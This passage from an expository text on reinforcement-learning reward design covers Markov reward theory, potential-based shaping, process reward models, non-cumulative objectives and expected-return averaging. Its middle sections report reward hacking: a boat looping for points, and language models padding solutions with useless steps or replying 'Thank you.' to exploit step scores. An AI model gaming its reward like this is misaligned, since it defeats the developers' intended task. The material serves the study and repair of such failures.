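A discount that depends on the state and action removes the contradiction. Suppose a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. Staying on the high path is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. Taking one more step before going down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 on the high path and 0.875 × 80 = 70 on the middle path.

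Pitis derives this kind of utility from seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but they apply to a starting state combined with a policy rather than to a finished run. Pitis's reason is that a finished run doesn't show which risks the agent took and escaped. The other three axioms are as follows:

- Two policies are equally good from a given state if they lead to the same behaviour from there.
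- Preferences are dynamically consistent, so the agent ranks plans for the next step in the same order before and after its current action.
- Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the value closer to that of following it forever.

These axioms even allow some discount factors above 1. Suppose the agent slips from the high path to the middle path half the time, and a step along the high path has a discount of 1.2. If the agent goes straight down after slipping, the value U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80), which gives U = 182.5. The value is finite because the agent almost certainly won't stay on the high path forever.

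Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount below 1, some Markov reward makes the best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. Only worse policies can get incorrect values, as in the cliff example, where the optimal agent still goes down to the low path. That may be good enough if the agent finds the best policy, but if training stops earlier, the worse of two imperfect policies may have the higher expected return.

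### Abel's two counterexamples

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues asked whether Markov rewards can express goals stated as a set of acceptable policies, or as an ordering of policies or runs. Bowling and colleagues discuss two kinds of counterexample from that paper, both in an environment with two states and two actions, a₁ and a₂.

In the steady-state counterexample, the only acceptable policy chooses a₂ in the first state and a₁ in the second. Choosing a₂ in the first state keeps the agent there, so it never reaches the second. A policy that chooses a₂ in both states therefore behaves the same way, and the two policies score the same under any reward.

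Bowling and colleagues say this goal violates their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. The assumption seems reasonable if we care about results, but it excludes goals about what an agent would do in situations that never arise, such as having a guard who would refuse an illegal order even if nobody ever gives one.

In the entailment counterexample, a policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in the two states, either a₁ then a₂ or a₂ then a₁. If both of these policies are optimal under some Markov reward, each action must be optimal in each state, so choosing a₁ in both states is also optimal, even though it isn't acceptable.

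Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal γ-indifference. The better action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first, as in Ann's choice between a right shoe and an apple. Abel and others showed in 2022 that adding information to the state resolves this counterexample.

### Objectives with different time preferences

A Markov reward can also fail when we combine objectives that each have one. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example about procrastination. At each step, an agent either works or plays. Playing earns 0.5 for the play objective, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working earns 0.3 for the work objective, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

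| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same four plans with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the combined preference is indifferent whenever every objective is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. If the combined preference is also dynamically consistent, each objective's discount must equal the combined discount. So if the objectives' discounts differ, a consistent combination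 with Markov rewards is impossible in general. If they are all equal, a weighted sum of the rewards works.

To avoid the contradiction, the weights have to depend on the history. We multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after each step. After one step of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for one more step first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

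The new weights keep the agent acting on the preferences it had at the start. After ten steps, play counts about 1/357 as much relative to work as it did at first. These weights may suit someone who wants to keep to a plan, but Pitis argues they are a poor rule for a system that serves several generations. Their preferences may change, and perfect dynamic consistency would leave later generations following the first generation's wishes.

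### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Most critics and defenders of the reward hypothesis can accept all these theorems. They disagree about which goals the hypothesis should cover and whether a designer may add information to the state. Ann's preferences are a counterexample if the state is fixed in advance, but not if the designer may add "left shoe held" to it.

A defender of the hypothesis can say that choosing a suitable state is part of specifying a task. Bowling and colleagues' results support this, because a state that contains enough of the history turns the history-dependent reward into a Markov one. They also point out that people's irrational behaviour isn't a counterexample, since someone can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a desired action in each state, because we can then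 give a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other.

David Silver and colleagues made the stronger claim in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. The results about Markov rewards don't test this directly, because they concern which goals a reward can express rather than which abilities an agent will develop by pursuing it.

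Adding information to the state doesn't help with goals that violate the four axioms. One such goal is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another at or above a limit. For example, a robot might have to be as fast as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, used constrained problems like this in 2020 to challenge the hypothesis.

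| Option | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is better than B, because B breaks the safety limit. But an equal chance of B or C has an expected speed of 2.5 and an expected safety score of 0, while an equal chance of A or C has an expected speed of 0.5 and an expected safety score of 0.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the mixture with B is better because it is faster, which violates the independence axiom.

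Bowling and colleagues reply that such goals also violate a condition that is harder to reject, which is that the best plan for what to do after an event should still be the best plan once the event has happened. Here, the robot would accept B before the coin toss only because it might get C instead. Once C is no longer possible, it should prefer A. A resolute chooser would keep to the original plan anyway. The trade-off also makes sense if the limit applies to an average, as a limit on a factory's yearly emissions might.

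An absolute prohibition causes a different problem. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider a goal that ranks every plan with any chance of an unacceptable event below every plan without one, and ranks the safe plans by expected utility. If we add the same chance of disaster to a good safe run and to a mediocre one, the two become equally bad, which violates independence. Continuity fails too, and no reward represents this goal, even one that depends on the whole history. They also show that optimal policies can still exist for goals that no reward expresses.

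The third challenge concerns risk. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer wants to maximise the mean return minus four times its variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1, which scores 1. The agent therefore has to remember the first reward to follow the best policy.

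Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding information to the state. If the state includes the first reward, a Markov reward can produce the best policy. But it can't reproduce the designer's whole ranking, because the variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. A guaranteed return of 1 scores 1, and a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0. If we mix each with a guaranteed 0 at equal probability, the first scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and the second still scores 0, so the preference reverses.

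Whether this matters depends on whether a reward must rank all policies correctly or only identify the best one. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, require the full ranking because training often fails to find the best policy. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. Reward machines, for example, track progress with a small set of internal states, much as a record of the left shoe does, and change the reward accordingly. Linear temporal logic expresses conditions on a whole run, such as "eventually reach the office".

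Subramani and colleagues find that reward machines, linear temporal logic and average reward can each express tasks that the others can't. They define a Markov reward as one with a fixed discount below 1, so they count average reward as a separate method, whereas Bowling and colleagues' theorem includes it. The most expressive methods in the comparison can represent almost any ordering of policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general.

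Many reward models trained on human judgements assign a number to each transition. This design assumes, before any training, that the task has a Markov reward. If people's judgements of a step depend on earlier steps that the model's input leaves out, the model can't represent those judgements, even with more data of the same kind.

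## How summed step rewards go wrong in training, and how to repair them

A reward that misranks some runs does no harm if the agent never produces them, but training searches for the runs with the highest total, so it tends to find those that the reward overrates. An agent may collect the same bonus repeatedly, or add steps that score well but achieve nothing. It may also maximise the sum of step rewards when the intended goal can't be expressed as a sum.

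### Bonuses that the agent can collect in a loop

If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that acts at random may never receive it. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

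OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known later case, a boat race. In the game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course rather than by advancing around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

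DeepMind (2020) presents the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. By OpenAI's account, however, the points were the game's own score, which the developers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing. If a bonus is added to a reward for the real goal, we can repair the reward by changing the bonus so that it no longer distorts that goal. The boat had no reward for finishing, so we would first have to add one.

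Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never changes which policy is best. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′.

Suppose a delivery robot moves between a depot, a lobby and an office. Each step has a reward of −1, except the step into the office, which earns 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. To speed up learning, a designer might pay a flat bonus of 5 for every move from the depot to the lobby. Alternatively, she could set the potentials at 2 for the depot, 5 for the lobby and 0 for the office, which gives these bonuses:

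- depot to lobby: 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5
- lobby to depot: 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2
- lobby to office: 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5

The table shows the discounted return of three routes.

| Route | No bonus | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, lobby, office | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Depot, lobby, depot, lobby, office | 4.58 | 13.63 | 2.58 |
| Back and forth between depot and lobby forever | −10 | 16.3 | −12 |

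With the flat bonus, taking one detour earns a higher return than taking none, and never delivering the parcel earns the highest return. The potential-based bonus lowers every return by 2, so it does not change their ranking. For the route with the detour, the potential-based bonuses add up to 2.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.81 × 2.5 − 0.729 × 5 = −2.

The intermediate potentials always cancel in this way. Over a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

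γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the path ends in a state with potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it starts. The same is true of a path that never ends if γ is below 1, since γᵀ shrinks towards 0.

Klassen presents the proof using Q-values, where the Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then acting optimally. Adding the bonus lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. A similar identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

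Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may lead to a worse policy unless we know something more about the environment. For example, if we knew that the robot could not return to the depot, we could safely use the flat bonus, because the robot would collect it exactly once on every route. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

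The ideal potential for each state is the return the agent could get from there by acting optimally, which is 8 from the depot and 10 from the lobby. With those potentials, the total reward is 0 for both correct moves and −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −3.8 for going back from the lobby to the depot. The agent is then penalized immediately for all the return that a mistake loses, so it doesn't have to plan ahead. Designers don't know these values in advance, but they can estimate them. In a grid world where a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, the experiments Klassen describes used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

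Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them, if the second agent's initial Q-values come from the potential. So a potential works like a first guess about which states are good. A bad guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve.

The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. Suppose the robot can break down in the lobby, and the designer leaves the potential of that final state at 5. The robot then keeps the lobby's 5 if it breaks down but loses it if it delivers the parcel, so the bonus favours breaking down. Setting the potential to 0 in every final state avoids this. A time limit can cause the same problem if it cuts an episode short in the lobby and the engineers treat the cutoff as the episode's end.

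### Step scores that pay for extra reasoning

Language models usually solve mathematical problems in written steps. Developers can reward a correct final answer, which gives the model one signal for the whole solution, or use a process reward model, a network that scores each step. Suppose the steps of one solution score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, where the last step contains an error that ruins the answer. The steps of a second solution score 0.6 each. A third solution has ten doubtful steps that score 0.3 each.

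| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Ten steps at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.216 | 0.000006 |

Summing the step rewards favours the longest solution and ranks the one with the fatal error above the one without it. Averaging them removes the advantage of length, but two good steps can still offset the error. To limit reward hacking (the exploitation of errors in the reward), *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average when fitting its process reward model.

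If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a step reward equal to the logarithm of this probability. Adding these rewards gives the logarithm of the product, so a single fatal step can sharply lower the sum. Since the logarithm of a probability is never above 0, extra steps never raise the total, but leaving out necessary steps may raise it.

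Gao, Xu and colleagues observed the problem with length during training in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of the step scores. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Training with only the reward for correct answers raised this to 30.6%. When the step scores were added, accuracy dropped to 11.2% after the first pass through the training problems and fell further in later passes.

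For example, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote sensible steps that scored 0.93 to 0.98, then kept adding steps that consisted of a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The process reward model gave these steps low scores, about 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still added to the total, and the return reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 in these experiments.

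The problem comes from where zero falls on the reward scale. A classifier's probability that a step is correct runs from 0 to 1, so every step gets a positive reward unless that probability is exactly 0. Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, both of which still use the sum of the step rewards.

The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.6, the solution that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets a total of −0.4, and the one that scored 0.6 three times gets 0. A useless step that scores 0.12 now lowers the total by 0.48.

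The second, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The intermediate scores cancel as potentials do, so the step rewards for the whole solution add up to the first step's score. The model writes the first step and can improve its score, so Delta isn't quite a potential-based bonus. But that score is at most 1, so it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

The model's accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores added less than one percentage point to the accuracy that training on correct answers had achieved. Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies on artificial solutions: a fixed penalty per step and a correction for length. When the last sentence was repeated enough times, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

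### The experiments on summed and minimum credit

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, consider the sum itself the main cause of such failures. They point out that developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually compare each solution's lowest step score, and they propose training on the minimum too. Each step up to the worst one then gets credit equal to the worst score, and later steps get none.

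The method multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with weights that add up to 1, and sums the results as usual. Low scores get most of the weight. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of about 0.201, and three scores of 0.6 give 0.6. The training code needs no other change.

Cheng and colleagues describe a nine-step solution from training in which the first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out, with errors. Summed credit gave the first planning step an advantage of 2.54 and the first incorrect step an advantage of −1.07. Training would therefore make the model more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution, until it only plans. The minimum form, which had milder weights in this illustration, gave every step a negative advantage, from −0.14 for the first step to −0.32 for the first incorrect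 one.

For the main experiments, they trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as correct or incorrect. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
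| Step scores, minimum form | 49.3% |
| Step scores, minimum form, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |
| Step scores, summed, with or without correct answers | about 30% |

Both runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25. Their 30% accuracy was measured at step 80, while the other trained models' results come from the best saved checkpoint. Training with the minimum form was stable for the first 200 steps. It took about 30% as many steps as training on correct answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

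The mixed reward's advantage on this model is less secure than it looks from its 53.3% average, because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a small competition set on which the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two successful methods scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the mixture averaged about 46% and each of the others about 45%. On the two other language models, however, the mixture led by 2 to 4 points.

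The minimum form also failed eventually when the model had no other reward. At training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments that didn't also reward correct answers. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Their process reward model scores each step using only the text so far, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. The minimum can only fall or stay the same as a solution gets longer, so it removes the reward for padding but encourages the model to write less.

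Another run used doubled step scores along with rewards for correct answers. Training collapsed at step 365, four steps after the answer checker first accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct. The checker was also giving faulty rewards, so changing how the step scores combine would not have been enough.

Later surveys, including *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), repeat the argument for the minimum. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues tested the method again in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). They reused Cheng and colleagues' code and the same three language models with two other process reward models. One had learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and the other from the same solutions without the labels, using the probabilities a language model assigned to each step being correct.

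With the labelled reward model, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, even with the minimum form. Training of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred iterations. With the unlabelled reward model, both Math models finished training without any sign of reward hacking, even though they received no reward for correct answers. Training of the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed before the end with both reward models.

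These results contradict Cheng and colleagues' claim that reward hacking is inevitable when the process reward model is the only source of reward, and they show that the minimum form doesn't guarantee stability. Gadetsky and colleagues don't fully know why one reward model was harder to exploit. All their runs with step scores used the minimum form, so the results don't show how a sum would have performed.

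Two groups found that adding raw, positive step scores ruined training, which is fairly strong evidence against doing so. The evidence that the minimum is the best replacement is weaker. Clip and Delta stabilised training while keeping a sum, though with different language models and reward models, and the collapse that Cheng and colleagues observed shows only that the plain sum fails. Comparing the minimum with a clipped sum on the same models would show how much the minimum itself contributes. The minimum also discards information, because it gives a solution with one weak step the same score as one in which every step is equally weak.

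Another possibility is to use step scores only at the start of training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on agents that edit video with software tools. When the step scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished task fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. On the first three types of task, the agent then scored 0.568 on average, compared with 0.559 for training on the finished task alone. The gain is small, but the agent also kept some of the habits the step scores had encouraged, such as longer reasoning and more frequent reflection.

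### Goals that depend on the best or worst step

Some goals are not sums of step scores, even if every score is accurate. In drug discovery, for example, an agent may build and modify a molecule step by step, but only the best molecule it finds matters. A sum can favour a path with many mediocre molecules over a path with a single excellent one.

Using the minimum causes another problem when scores are random. Suppose a robot carries an antique clock on a trip with two legs, and what matters is how rough the rougher leg is. We score each leg for smoothness and value the trip at the lower score. The first leg scores 2 or 10 with equal probability. For the second, the robot can take a corridor, which always scores 5, or a lift, which scores 12 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the expected value of the trip.

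| Second leg | After a first leg of 2 | After a first leg of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 5 |
| Lift | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The robot should take the corridor if the first leg was rough and the lift if it was smooth, which gives an expected value of 3.75. If it has to make the same choice in both cases, its expected value is 3.5 whichever route it takes. So it has to know the first score to choose the best route, just as the agent choosing between a right shoe and an apple had to know its first pick.

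*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses state augmentation to turn such goals into ordinary sums. Here the only addition to the state is the lowest score so far, and the reward for each step is again the change it makes to the value of the run. A first leg that scores 10 earns a reward of 10. Taking the corridor, which scores 5, then earns 5 − 10 = −5, so the rewards add up to 5, the lower of the two scores. Because the new task is a standard one, existing results apply to it, including the proof of convergence for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience.

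How much harder learning becomes depends on the size of the record. A maximum or minimum needs one extra number, and an average needs two, the sum so far and the number of steps. If there are 100 locations and ten possible smoothness scores, recording the lowest score turns 100 states into up to 1,000. An algorithm that learns each state separately then needs correspondingly more experience, while a neural network may be able to generalise from one recorded score to another. A small record of constant size was enough for every objective considered in the paper.

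### Changing the Bellman recursion

We can sometimes avoid a larger state by changing how the algorithm combines rewards. Standard methods use the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value as the expected value of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the goal is the largest single reward rather than their sum, we could take the larger of these two terms instead of adding them. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) derives a recursion for the expected maximum, motivated by drug discovery, and proves that it converges.

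If nothing is random, such a recursion gives the right answer for a maximum or a minimum. Improving the rest of the run never makes the whole run worse, so the agent can plan the rest without knowing what came before.

When outcomes are random, a recursion that keeps only an expected value for each state can fail. In the example of the robot with the clock, the expected score from the lobby between the two legs is 5 for the corridor and 6.5 for the lift, so the recursion always selects the lift. It then calculates the trip's value as ½ × min(2, 6.5) + ½ × min(10, 6.5) = 4.25, but the true expected value of always taking the lift is 3.5. The two differ because the expected minimum of two scores is generally not the minimum of one score and the other's expected value.

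Products don't have this problem. If a run's value is the product of its step scores, the expected value from any step onward is that step's score times the expected product of the later scores. The agent doesn't need to remember earlier scores, as long as none is negative. This is a special case of the rule that gives each transition a reward and a multiplier, with every reward set to 0.

Adding the logarithms of the scores would rank finished runs in the same order as multiplying the scores. But as with separate goods, when outcomes depend on chance, training on the expected sum of logarithms can favour a different policy from training on the expected product.

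### Reward machines

Often the relevant history is not a score but a stage in a task. A reward machine represents the stages as a small set of machine states, and specifies which events move the task from one to another and what each move earns. For the robot that should ring the recipient's bell once before handing over a parcel, three states are enough:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
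|---|---|---|---|
| Not rung | Rings the bell | 1 | Rung |
| Rung | Rings the bell | 0 | Rung |
| Rung | Hands over the parcel | 10 | Delivered |

The agent observes the machine state along with its location, so the reward is Markov again. With 100 locations and three machine states, there are at most 300 combinations, and tracking them takes less memory than recording the whole history. The agent no longer gets a reward for the second ring.

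A reward machine can express any reward that depends on finitely many stages, including tasks with a fixed order, alternatives or prohibited events. It can't count without limit or track a continuous score exactly. Someone also has to define the events and write software to detect them. If that software wrongly identifies a doorbell in a film as the recipient's bell, the machine moves to the wrong state and the robot gets a reward it hasn't earned.

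When a task is divided into stages, the agent needn't learn each one from scratch. Because the designer knows the machine, the algorithm can take one observed movement, calculate the reward it would have produced in each machine state, and update all the estimates. Potentials also help. Klassen describes a grid world in which an agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records the number of flags collected, n, and one of the potentials is −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. This gives the agent an early signal of progress, and the bonuses still cancel along the path.

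### Sets in which a second copy adds little

Suppose a security robot should see as many different doors as possible. It sees six doors from spot A, five from spot B (four of which are also visible from A), and three others from spot C. Adding these counts gives 11 for A and B and 9 for A and C, but A and B together cover only seven different doors, while A and C cover nine. A summed reward would also give the robot six points at every step for standing still at A.

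The number of doors seen is a submodular function of the set of spots, meaning that adding a spot to a set never contributes more new doors than adding it to a subset. We can turn this function into a sum by rewarding each step only for new doors. B is then worth five points on its own and one point after A. But the state has to record which doors the robot has already seen, and with 20 doors there are 2²⁰ possible records, slightly more than a million. A reward machine would need the same number of machine states.

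*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding the best policy with submodular rewards is intractable in general, and so is guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best result, however small. Its algorithm, SubPO, does guarantee a fixed fraction under simplifying assumptions. SubPO also performed well in experiments with large state spaces, but those results don't guarantee good performance outside the assumptions. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) tries to reduce the computation by removing states before training.

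The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method that solves a sequence of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The method also covers sets whose items complement each other, and sets that mix complements and substitutes. Its guarantees depend on curvature, a measure of how strongly an item's contribution changes with the rest of the set, and are most useful when the goal is already close to a sum.

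| Repair | Goals it can express | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record in the state | Any function of the run, if the record is large enough | More states and usually more experience; standard guarantees remain |
| Reward machine | Goals with finitely many stages | Someone must define the stages and detect the events |
| Changed recursion | Products; maxima and minima if nothing is random | No extra states, but a maximum or minimum can come out wrong under chance |
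| Submodular methods | Sets in which further items add less | No fixed fraction of the best result in general |

### Checks for a proposed step reward

1. Write down what a whole run is worth without referring to its steps. Value a few runs this way, including a very short one and a very long one, and see whether the summed step rewards rank them in the same order.
2. Look for loops that bring the agent back to the same state, and add up the bonuses around each one. If a loop pays, replace the bonus with a difference of potentials and set the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end.
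3. Append a useless step to a good run, then cut a good run short. If either change raises the total, move the zero of the step score or reward the final result separately.
4. Put one fatal error into an otherwise excellent run. If the run still beats a plain but correct one, try a product or a minimum, and check whether the agent needs to know its earlier scores.
5. Repeat the most valuable step. If the second copy should count for less, add a record of the first to the state, or use a reward machine if a few stages are enough.
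6. During training, measure the real outcome separately, even if it isn't part of the reward. If the step rewards rise while the outcome gets worse, reduce their weight or stop.

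## When averaging over episodes is the right objective

Even if the step rewards combine to score each episode correctly, training still has to combine the episodes. The algorithm usually averages the returns from many episodes and changes the policy to raise that average. Because the average estimates the expected return, this method ranks policies by expected return. That ranking is right for the designers only if their value is linear in return, meaning that an extra unit of return is worth the same to them however much they already have.

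### The statistical reason for averaging

Returns vary between episodes, so a single episode is poor evidence about a policy. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent returns approaches the expected return. The typical error of this average is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of episodes. If the standard deviation is 6, the average is typically off by 0.6 after 100 episodes and by 0.06 after 10,000.

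This makes averaging a good way to estimate expected return, but it isn't a reason to maximize expected return. We can use the same episodes to estimate the expectation of any function of the return. For example, if a designer's utility for a run is the square root of its return, we can average the square roots of the returns.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies maximising expected utility, so it justifies maximising expected return only if the return is a utility. The return is a utility if somebody derived the rewards from preferences over lotteries, as in the Markov Reward Theorem, but it may not be if it counts parcels, points or dollars. To check, we can ask the designer whether a certain return of 6 is exactly as good as a coin toss between 0 and 12, and then repeat the question with other amounts. If she ever prefers one to the other, her utility isn't linear in return.

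### A hundred runs of two policies

Suppose the return is the number of parcels a robot delivers in a run. Under policy A, the robot uses a ramp and always delivers 5. Under policy B, it relies on a goods lift and delivers 12 if the lift works and 0 if it doesn't, each with probability ½. The expected returns are 5 and 6, so training on the average return selects B.

If the owner's utility for a single run is the square root of the return, she should choose A, because its expected utility is √5, or about 2.24, while the alternative's is ½ × √12, or about 1.73. For a hundred runs, the better choice depends on how she values the runs together and on whether they all use the same lift.

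| What the owner values | A | B, a hundred separate lifts | B, one shared lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total return | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Expected sum of the runs' square roots | 223.6 | 173.2 | 173.2 |
| Expected square root of the total | 22.4 | 24.5 | 17.3 |

An owner who cares only about the number of parcels should choose B. If each run serves a different office, and each office needs its first few parcels most, she should add the square roots and choose A, however many runs there are. If all the parcels go to one office, she should take the square root of the total instead. B is then better if the robots use separate lifts that fail independently, because its total is usually near 600 and falls below 500 about 4% of the time. B is already better with three runs, where the expected square root of the total is 3.89 for B and 3.87 for A. But if one lift serves all hundred robots,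 B's total is either 1,200 or 0, and A is better.

Averaging returns is therefore right in general only if the owner's value is a sum over runs and each run's term is linear in its return. We can use the test for additive independence to check whether the value is a sum. For two runs of policy B, we ask the owner whether she minds if the lifts either both work or both fail. If she values the square root of the total, she does mind, because her expected value is 2.45 in that case and 3.46 when exactly one lift works.

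Many models of repeated decisions nevertheless add up utilities across stages. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) argues that this is inconsistent with von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Suppose a sure prize has utility α and a gamble has utility ½. Taking the sure prize in k of n rounds gives a sum of αk + ½(n − k). To maximize this sum, a person should take the sure prize every time if α > ½ and never if α < ½, whatever n is. But someone who cares about her total winnings may have good reason to gamble in a long series and not in a short one. The argument doesn't affect the owner who serves a hundred separate offices, because she values each run by itself.

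Running many copies of one policy can resemble the shared lift, because the copies have the same weights and an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others, even in different buildings. Suppose there is a probability q that one coin toss decides all hundred runs of policy B, and that the runs are otherwise independent. For the owner who values the square root of the total, A is better once q exceeds about 29%. B's expected return per run is 6 whatever q is, so training on the average return can't take q into account. To estimate q, the developers would have to run many copies under the same conditions and see whether they fail together.

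### Samuelson's bet

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) describes a bet he offered some colleagues at lunch. A colleague would win $200 if a coin landed on the side he picked and lose $100 otherwise. One colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take a hundred such bets. He thought the law of large numbers would then make him virtually certain to come out ahead.

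The colleague's probabilities were right. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. Samuelson still called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every wealth level the series could lead to must also refuse the series.

In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson gives a version of the proof that starts from the last bet. However the first 99 bets turn out, the colleague would rather not take the hundredth, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on, until taking no bets is best. The proof assumes he would refuse a single bet at any wealth from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. Samuelson warned in a footnote that without this condition, a long series might well be worth accepting.

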